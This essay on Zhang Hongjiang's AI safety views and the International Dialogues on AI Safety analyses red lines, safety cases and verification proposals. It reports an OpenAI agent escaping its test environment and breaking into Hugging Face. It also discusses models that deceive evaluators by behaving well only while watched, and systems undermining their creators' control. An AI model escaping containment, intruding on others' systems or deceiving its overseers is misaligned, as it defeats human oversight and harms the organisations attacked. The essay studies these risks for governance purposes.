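Li answered that a small model might also score 90 in its own field and cost less. Zhang said that ChatGPT had already killed translation software. When Li mentioned American companies that had found GPT-4 expensive and hard to adapt to their work, Zhang replied that GPT-4 had not reached 90 points yet. This makes his position almost impossible to refute, since he can explain any failure of a general model by saying it isn't good enough yet. Li also pointed out that other search engines survive alongside Google. Zhang said that Microsoft had won only 3 percent of the market in more than twenty years, which is a fair answer about market share but doesn't show that specialised products have no place.

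The dispute also matters for safety. If Li is right, a country could get much of the benefit of AI from narrow systems, which are easier to test, while developing general ones slowly and carefully. Zhang's view implies that the most useful systems are also the ones he fears most, and that companies that hold back will lose their customers. This helps explain why he warns about general AI but still expects everyone to build it.

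### From deception to accidents

Zhang repeated the warning to other audiences that spring. On 21 April 2024 he gave a keynote on AI and society at NYU Shanghai. The event announcement, NYU Shanghai's *AI for Society* (2024), opened with the question of how critical AI safety is to humanity. In a June interview with the Financial Times, *AI systems should never be able to deceive humans* (2024), he also called for international collaboration.

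Deception deserves to be singled out because developers judge whether a model is safe mostly by how it behaves in tests, and a model that can deceive them may behave well only while they watch. As a rule for engineers, however, the headline is too strict, because a model that can write a convincing villain or bluff at poker already has the ability to deceive. Developers can more realistically try to keep a model from deceiving them and look for signs that it has.

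On 24 September 2026, at the FutureChina Global Forum in Singapore, Zhang discussed an actual case with the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. He said that in July an OpenAI agent had escaped the closed environment where the company was testing it and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In Yicai Global's *Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says* (2026), he called this a very important event. He was alarmed by how it happened rather than by the harm it did, because nobody had designed the agent to do harm, yet it could plan its own behaviour "without realizing the risks involved".

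In the longer Chinese version of the interview, Zhang distinguishes three dangers: bad people may use a good model, someone may build a model with bad intentions, and a model built with good intentions may cause damage while carrying out a task. He finds such accidents the most frightening.

This supplies much of what the 2024 speech lacked. An agent can get out of control without hating anyone or wanting power. It needs a goal, enough skill to get around whatever blocks it, and too little regard for why people put the obstacle there. LeCun's answer, that designers will choose harmless goals, is less reassuring if an agent with a harmless goal can break into another organisation's computers.

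Zhang added that AI may have crossed some of the red lines that he and other scientists had endorsed in 2024. The break-in fits the red line on cyberattacks. Nothing in his account suggests that the agent copied or improved itself, and to threaten human survival, a system would also have to keep running, gather resources and resist attempts to switch it off. The incident is good evidence for the first part of the scenario he fears, but provides little evidence for the rest.

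He also cited the Mathematical Olympiad result. He said an AI with an IQ above 140 and a vast store of knowledge was "a frightening prospect". An IQ score ranks people against other people, so it means little for a machine that can be brilliant at algebra and poor at something a child can do. He was much less worried about some mathematicians' fear that AI would spoil their subject. He said computers had once freed researchers from laborious calculation, and AI would help them in a similar way.

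Zhang's view of open models shifted between 2024 and 2026. In 2024 he favoured them because outsiders could check them more easily, and he wanted every model to pass a safety certification before release. In 2026 he emphasised that open models are easier to misuse than closed ones, because people can download and easily retrain them. Both points are true, but the second is awkward for BAAI, which gives its models away.

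### The nuclear comparison

Zhang often compares AI with nuclear power stations or nuclear weapons tests. He uses the power station comparison to argue for spending on AI safety. On the 2024 panel he said he had heard at a closed meeting that 95 percent of research and development spending on nuclear plant equipment went into safety. If so, he asked, shouldn't 10 or 15 percent of AI spending go into safety?

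In 2026 Zhang said the idea came from the first International Dialogue on AI Safety, held near Oxford in 2023, where a Berkeley professor, probably Stuart Russell, asked the participants what share of nuclear research money went into safety. Zhang put the same question to Yicai's reporter, who guessed 95 percent. The figure therefore rests on a remark at a private meeting and a journalist's guess, and the English version of the interview gives the share only as "the majority".

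The 95 percent figure is hard to believe for nuclear research as a whole, because governments and companies also fund research into new reactor designs, cheaper fuel and fusion. It is more plausible for plant equipment, since almost every part of a reactor has some bearing on safety, but then the figure depends on how one labels the parts.

His proposal doesn't need the number. Ya-Qin Zhang also asked for ten percent at the China Development Forum on the day of Zhang Hongjiang's speech, according to Yicai Global's *10% of AI Budget Should Be Earmarked for Risk, Tsinghua Professor Says*. A more useful lesson from nuclear power is that builders spend so much on safety because regulators will not license a plant without it. Certifying every model, as Zhang Hongjiang suggests, would work the same way and would probably achieve more than a spending target, which companies could meet by renaming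 work they already do.

Zhang argues that AI is harder to police than nuclear weapons tests. A nuclear test shakes the ground, and satellites can photograph the sites, while an AI model is only software. Also, only a few states have nuclear programmes, whereas many competing companies build advanced models for profit.

The usual reply is that the most powerful models need enormous numbers of specialised chips, in large buildings that use a great deal of electricity, and inspectors can count or measure all of these. Zhang's own views support this reply, because an industry that needs as much equipment and money as he describes would be hard to hide. He told the 2024 panel that the belief in scale had set off a scramble for chips, then data centres, then power. He even defended Sam Altman's reported plan to raise $7 trillion for chips as a reasonable estimate of what further growth might need.

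But by counting chips, inspectors can learn only where someone could train a large model, not what the chips are doing. A model of a given ability also needs less hardware each year, so any limit based on hardware would have to keep tightening. Once the model exists, someone can copy it onto a few disks without a satellite detecting it. Zhang is therefore right about finished models but too pessimistic about the training of the largest ones, which is when governments have their best chance to check on each other.

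Zhang still works as an investor, and he told Yicai that he saw no bubble in AI infrastructure, which he considers the foundation of the next digital age. He said the spending was no higher, as a share of the economy, than railway spending in the nineteenth century. That comparison does not rule out a bubble, because railways were immensely useful and their investors still went through several crashes. His financial interest makes his warnings about AI more credible in one respect, since he would probably lose money if governments acted on them too strictly. It may also explain why he asks for more testing and international oversight but does not ask anyone to stop building.

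### The race

Zhang does not expect countries or companies to restrain themselves. He accepts that if one country stops, another will catch up, which is the main argument against slowing down. He concludes from this that countries have to coordinate and supervise one another. "National interests must yield in the face of risks to humanity's future survival," he told Yicai. He called it short-sighted to treat AI as a contest that one side must lose.

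Both governments had made that harder ten days earlier. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay calling for a global slowdown in AI and continued limits on advanced chip sales to China. On 13 September President Trump played down the idea of slowing AI, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". The next day China's foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and said that everyone should work together. The ministry objected mainly to the attempt to hold China back, but Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, reports that it rejected the slowdown too.

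Beijing does take AI risks seriously. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wanted such a system quickly. But Rao notes that one of the six main risks Chen listed was the threat to China's political regime. A government can reduce that risk by controlling what AI systems say and who uses them, without slowing the research that worries Zhang.

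Some of China's leading scientists also oppose a slowdown. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026, Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount" and that China should not hold AI back "because of one concern or another". *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) adds that Gao wanted regulation to make systems trustworthy. That would suit Zhang if making them trustworthy mostly took effort. But if it takes longer than making them powerful, development has to wait, and Gao's position doesn't allow for that. Zeng Yi, who had been the public voice of BAAI's 2019 principles, is more cautious. In an interview with China Daily in February 2026, he asked what would happen if a superintelligence turned out to be "super-malevolent".

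Chinese state media have adopted part of Zhang's reasoning. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), a Global Times article, quotes experts who argue that the winner of an AI race would still face its dangers. They direct this argument at Washington, while Zhang directs it at every government, including his own, which is harder to do in China.

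Zhang has been less specific about what coordination would involve. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that, from Beijing's perspective, it is unclear what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States restricts China's access to computing power. Zhang did not address this in Singapore. *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (Lee Li Ying, 2026) describes a more modest start suggested by Tan Kiat How, a Singaporean minister who spoke at the same forum. He thought countries with different rules could still agree on how to evaluate models and report incidents. Such an agreement would not stop a race, but it would let other governments learn about the next escaped agent without relying on the company that lost control of it.

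## What did the International Dialogues on AI Safety ask for, and what part did Zhang play?

Zhang Hongjiang signed the statements from the first three International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), and BAAI was the partner for the dialogue in Beijing. He was not one of the conveners, who were Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang. Bengio, of the University of Montreal, and Yao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science.

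| Meeting | Date | Main subject | Zhang Hongjiang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford | 18–20 October 2023 | Registration, audits and money for safety research | Signed |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | Five red lines | Signed, as founding chairman of the partner institute |
| Venice | September 2024 | Emergency plans, proof of safety, verification | Signed |
| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Deception by AI systems | Name missing from the list |
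| London | 17–19 April 2026 | AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks | Unknown |

### How the dialogues work

The Safe AI Forum, which Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk founded, organises the meetings with different partners each time. It began as a project of the research non-profit FAR.AI and became independent in the second half of 2024. According to FAR.AI's page *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, it takes no money from corporate AI laboratories.

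This is what diplomats call a "track two" meeting, in which people outside government discuss what their governments are not ready to negotiate. Heide co-wrote *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), which used research on earlier track-two meetings to advise organisers. It was published on the same day as the first IDAIS statement.

The scientists usually talk among themselves and write a statement before presenting it to people with power. In Beijing they met senior Chinese officials and company heads on the second day. In Venice, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), policy experts and former heads of state joined later in the meeting. One of them, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, also signed the statement.

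The statements, which the organisers call a consensus, show agreement only among the attendees who chose to sign them. Only some of the participants at Ditchley signed, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Dean Ya-Qin Zhang Jointly Convened the International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). Sceptics such as Yann LeCun are not among the signatories, and four of the Venice signatories worked for the Safe AI Forum itself.

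### Ditchley: a third of the budget

The organisers released the Ditchley statement on 31 October 2023, the day before the British government's AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) gives the text in English and Chinese, with 19 signatories. The signatories wrote in the English version that they believed AI "may pose" an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades, while the Chinese version is slightly stronger, with "will" instead of "may".

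Participants in the dialogues asked governments to register every model above a certain level of ability, including copies of open models. Governments would also monitor large data centres, track AI incidents and require developers to accept outside audits. Developers would have to tell the authorities how they expected their systems to behave in tests and after release. This requirement is clever because a developer whose predictions are repeatedly wrong does not understand its systems.

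The signatories also called for red lines but did not yet define them. If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut down every copy at once. A developer can do this if the model runs only on its own computers, but it is close to impossible for models that anyone can download, such as BAAI's, because nobody knows where all the copies are.

The most specific demand was that leading developers spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and that governments fund safety research in at least the same proportion. The Beijing statement repeated the figure the following March. Yet in Beijing that spring both Zhangs asked for only 10 or 15 percent, less than half the figure they had signed up to. They may have thought Chinese companies and officials were more likely to accept a smaller number.

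The lists of signatories also help to date Zhang's departure as BAAI's chairman. The Center for Human-Compatible AI called him chairman in October 2023, but a Chinese list from Tsinghua AIR called him an adviser to BAAI. Huang Tiejun had taken over by March 2024, when FAR.AI was describing him as the current chairman and Zhang as the founding one.

### Beijing: five red lines

The second meeting, at a hotel beside Beijing's Summer Palace, produced the best-known of the statements, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It sets five limits for AI systems:

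- Autonomous replication or improvement: no system should be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help. Creating a different system of similar or greater ability counts as well.
- Power-seeking: no system should act to increase its own power and influence "unduly".
- Help with weapons: no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
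- Cyberattacks: no system should be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- Deception: no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross one of the other lines.

The rule on deception covers only deception about the other four dangers, which makes it narrower and more practical than the blanket ban in the headline of Zhang's Financial Times interview that June.

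Other terms are harder to apply. An agent that earns money for its owner gains some influence, and the signatories did not explain when that becomes undue. The rule on self-improvement requires human approval and help. If a model designs its successor and an engineer approves each step after a quick look, that requirement is met, even though the engineer may not have understood much of the design.

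To enforce the limits, the signatories proposed that each country register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or ability. National regulators would adopt matching rules, and international auditors would check them. A country that failed the audit would lose access to global markets for its AI. The burden of proof would be on developers, who would have to show through thorough testing, numerical guarantees or mathematical proof that their systems would stay within the limits.

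Losing market access is a real penalty for a company that sells abroad. It would work less well between the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, because China already blocks many American AI products. It would also do little about open models, because people can download them even where the developer has no market access.

Zhang, Huang and BAAI's director, Wang Zhongyuan, signed. So did Li Hang of ByteDance, who had disagreed with Zhang about general models, and Zhang Peng, chief executive of the AI company Zhipu. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) names Zhang Hongjiang among the participants but does not credit him with any particular proposal. BAAI did not act quickly on what its leaders had signed. FlagEval still had no test for self-copying late that year.

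### Venice: proving that a system is safe

The Venice meeting dealt mainly with how to enforce the red lines. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), the signatories asked states to treat safety as an area for cooperation, separate from their competition over AI. They made three proposals.

Under emergency preparedness agreements, each country would have an authority to detect and respond to serious AI incidents. An international body would bring these authorities together and ensure that every country had at least model registration, disclosure of information about models, and "tripwires", which are warning signs agreed in advance. The authorities would also report incidents to one another and prepare plans for a catastrophe.

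The safety assurance framework would require developers to provide more proof of safety for more capable models. A model below an "early-warning threshold" would need only limited testing. A model above it might be close to a red line, so the developer would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis good enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe. States could have independent experts approve the safety case before the developer trained the model further or released it. Monitoring would continue after release, because AI systems may behave in new ways once they interact with many users and with one another.

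Taken literally, this condition is severe, because the same signatories wrote that scientists did not yet know how to control such advanced systems. If that was true, nobody could write an honest safety case for the most capable ones, and a strict regulator would have to stop them. In his own speeches and interviews, Zhang has never asked anyone to stop building AI, but he signed a proposal that could have had that result. Russell had said at Ditchley that developers who cannot show that their systems are safe "cannot build or deploy their systems."

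The third proposal was for research on verification. A government will not limit its own AI if it suspects that others are cheating, and it will not let foreign inspectors read its companies' secrets. The signatories therefore wanted methods that confirm a claim without revealing anything else, such as independent audits, tamper-resistant records in software and mechanisms built into AI chips. The chip mechanisms could record what kind of training the chips had done, which cannot be learned by counting chips.

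To pay for this, the signatories proposed international funds that would grow to "a significant fraction" of the world's spending on AI research and development, but they did not repeat the demand for a third.

### Shanghai and London

At the Shanghai meeting in July 2025, the signatories wrote that some AI systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to keep them safe and under control. They asked for strict testing before and after release, red lines that countries could verify, and systems with safety built into the design.

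In London, at the Royal Society, the participants shifted their focus from AI systems escaping control to people misusing them. They expected that within a year people with very few resources would be able to carry out some cyberattacks that previously only states could manage, and that the danger of biological attacks would develop more slowly. They called for tests before release, identity checks for users of the most dangerous models, and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids. They also said the United States and China had a particular responsibility for coordination. The full text is in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

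The London statement also shows how quickly the red line on cyberattacks became outdated. Its signatories wrote that leading models could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser. They wanted trusted defenders to get these models first, so that defenders could fix the weaknesses before attackers found them. This is probably more practical than forbidding the ability, but it accepts something very close to what the Beijing statement ruled out.

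*Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, a copy of the IDAIS website, does not list Zhang Hongjiang among the Shanghai signatories. The copy may be incomplete, because its Venice list omits Ya-Qin Zhang, who co-convened that meeting and whom FAR.AI records as a signatory. It is unclear whether Zhang Hongjiang signed the London declaration, because the text of Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names only the four conveners as signatories.

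If Zhang signed neither, that would not mean he had changed his mind. Nobody from BAAI is on the Shanghai list, and the partners there were two Shanghai institutions. Zeng Yi is also not on the list, but MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes him warning in April 2026 that there was no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough. Zhang was still citing the dialogues and their red lines in September 2026.

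### Did the statements change anything?

The statements are not binding, and a company gives up nothing by signing one. The Shanghai evidence also suggests that developers were getting closer to the red line on deception after 2024. It does not quite prove that they had crossed it, because a system crosses that line only if it consistently misleads people about the other dangers.

FAR.AI reported that the Chinese officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm" about the red lines, but did not name the officials. Their enthusiasm may have been politeness, since they had no duty to follow the statement. Ya-Qin Zhang went further in Venice, claiming that many governments, including China's, had used the statements when writing policies and regulations. As a convener, he was well placed to know but also had a reason to exaggerate. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) similarly credits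 the Ditchley and Beijing statements with informing later official negotiations.

There is better evidence that the dialogues influenced the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of Chinese institutions that presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. It launched in February 2025, alongside the Paris AI summit, and BAAI is a member. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reproduces a document from the launch, and several of the document's phrases are very close to the dialogues' statements.

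| Dialogues | Association's launch document |
|---|---|
| "cooperation on AI safety and governance is achievable despite geopolitical tensions" (Venice) | "strong willingness toward cooperation on AI safety and governance despite geopolitical tensions" |
| "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models" (Beijing) | "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models" |
| "scientific consensus on risks and red lines" (Venice) | "scientific consensus in terms of risks and red lines" |
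| "early-warning thresholds" (Venice) | "early warning thresholds" |

The Chinese version of the second phrase is even closer, since it has "distribution" where the English has "proliferation". The association's drafters are very unlikely to have arrived at all this independently, since some of the same people were involved. Yao, one of the dialogues' conveners, helped build the association, as did Zeng, the policy scholar Xue Lan and the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, who had all signed the Beijing and Venice statements.

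Singer and colleagues do not list Zhang among the association's main figures. His connection to it is through BAAI. On a panel at BAAI's June 2024 conference, Max Tegmark raised the idea of a Chinese safety institute, and several Chinese participants responded warmly. The researchers found no earlier sign that such an institute might be coming.

The association was also created because China needed a body that could talk to the institutes Britain and the United States had announced at Bletchley. Singer and colleagues think the government supported it mostly because it wanted a place in international discussions. The association carried forward ideas from the dialogues and could speak for China abroad, but it had no power to compel Chinese companies. As of June 2025, it appeared to have no separate staff or budget, and it did not test models.

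It is much harder to find their influence in what China's leaders say. In April 2025, seven months after Venice, the Politburo, the Communist Party's top policy body, held a study session on AI that warned of "unprecedented risks" and called for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. The Venice signatories had asked for much the same things. But the party had already called for a system to supervise AI safety in July 2024, two months before Venice, and had listed it with pandemics and cybersecurity, so emergency response was an obvious measure to add.

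President Xi Jinping was more explicit in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, when he called for constant improvements in the measures that "forestall loss of control" and said that AI must always remain under human control (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026). Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's *Forum* that this is his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI, but she is not sure he meant the same thing by it as the dialogues' scientists do. An essay published the day before his speech in the party's main theoretical journal suggested a broader concern with preserving human judgement and power.

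Most of Xi's language is older than the dialogues. In 2021, an advisory body to China's science ministry asked for AI to be "always under human control". Xue chaired that body, so he may have brought the idea to the dialogues rather than taken it from them. In July 2023, three months before Ditchley, China's ambassador to the United Nations wanted people to be able to "press the stop button". According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, Premier Li Qiang described human control as a red line in January 2024, two months before the scientists met in Beijing.

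Xi also had other reasons to speak more strongly in 2026. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group points out in the same forum that Chinese models had nearly caught up with American ones. When they were further behind, Chinese officials could treat the dangers of the most advanced systems as a distant problem. Now a Chinese company might cause the first serious accident, and a country that wants to lead the world on AI has to address other countries' concerns.

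Internal papers showing officials working from an IDAIS statement, or a convincing account from someone who drafted a policy, would settle the question. Without either, the best test is whether China adopts the dialogues' more unusual proposals, which people are less likely to think of independently than "human control". One example is requiring a safety case once a model passes an early-warning threshold. Xi proposed nothing that specific. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China expected his speech to lead to more testing of models before release, and the details of any such rules would be worth comparing with the Venice statement.
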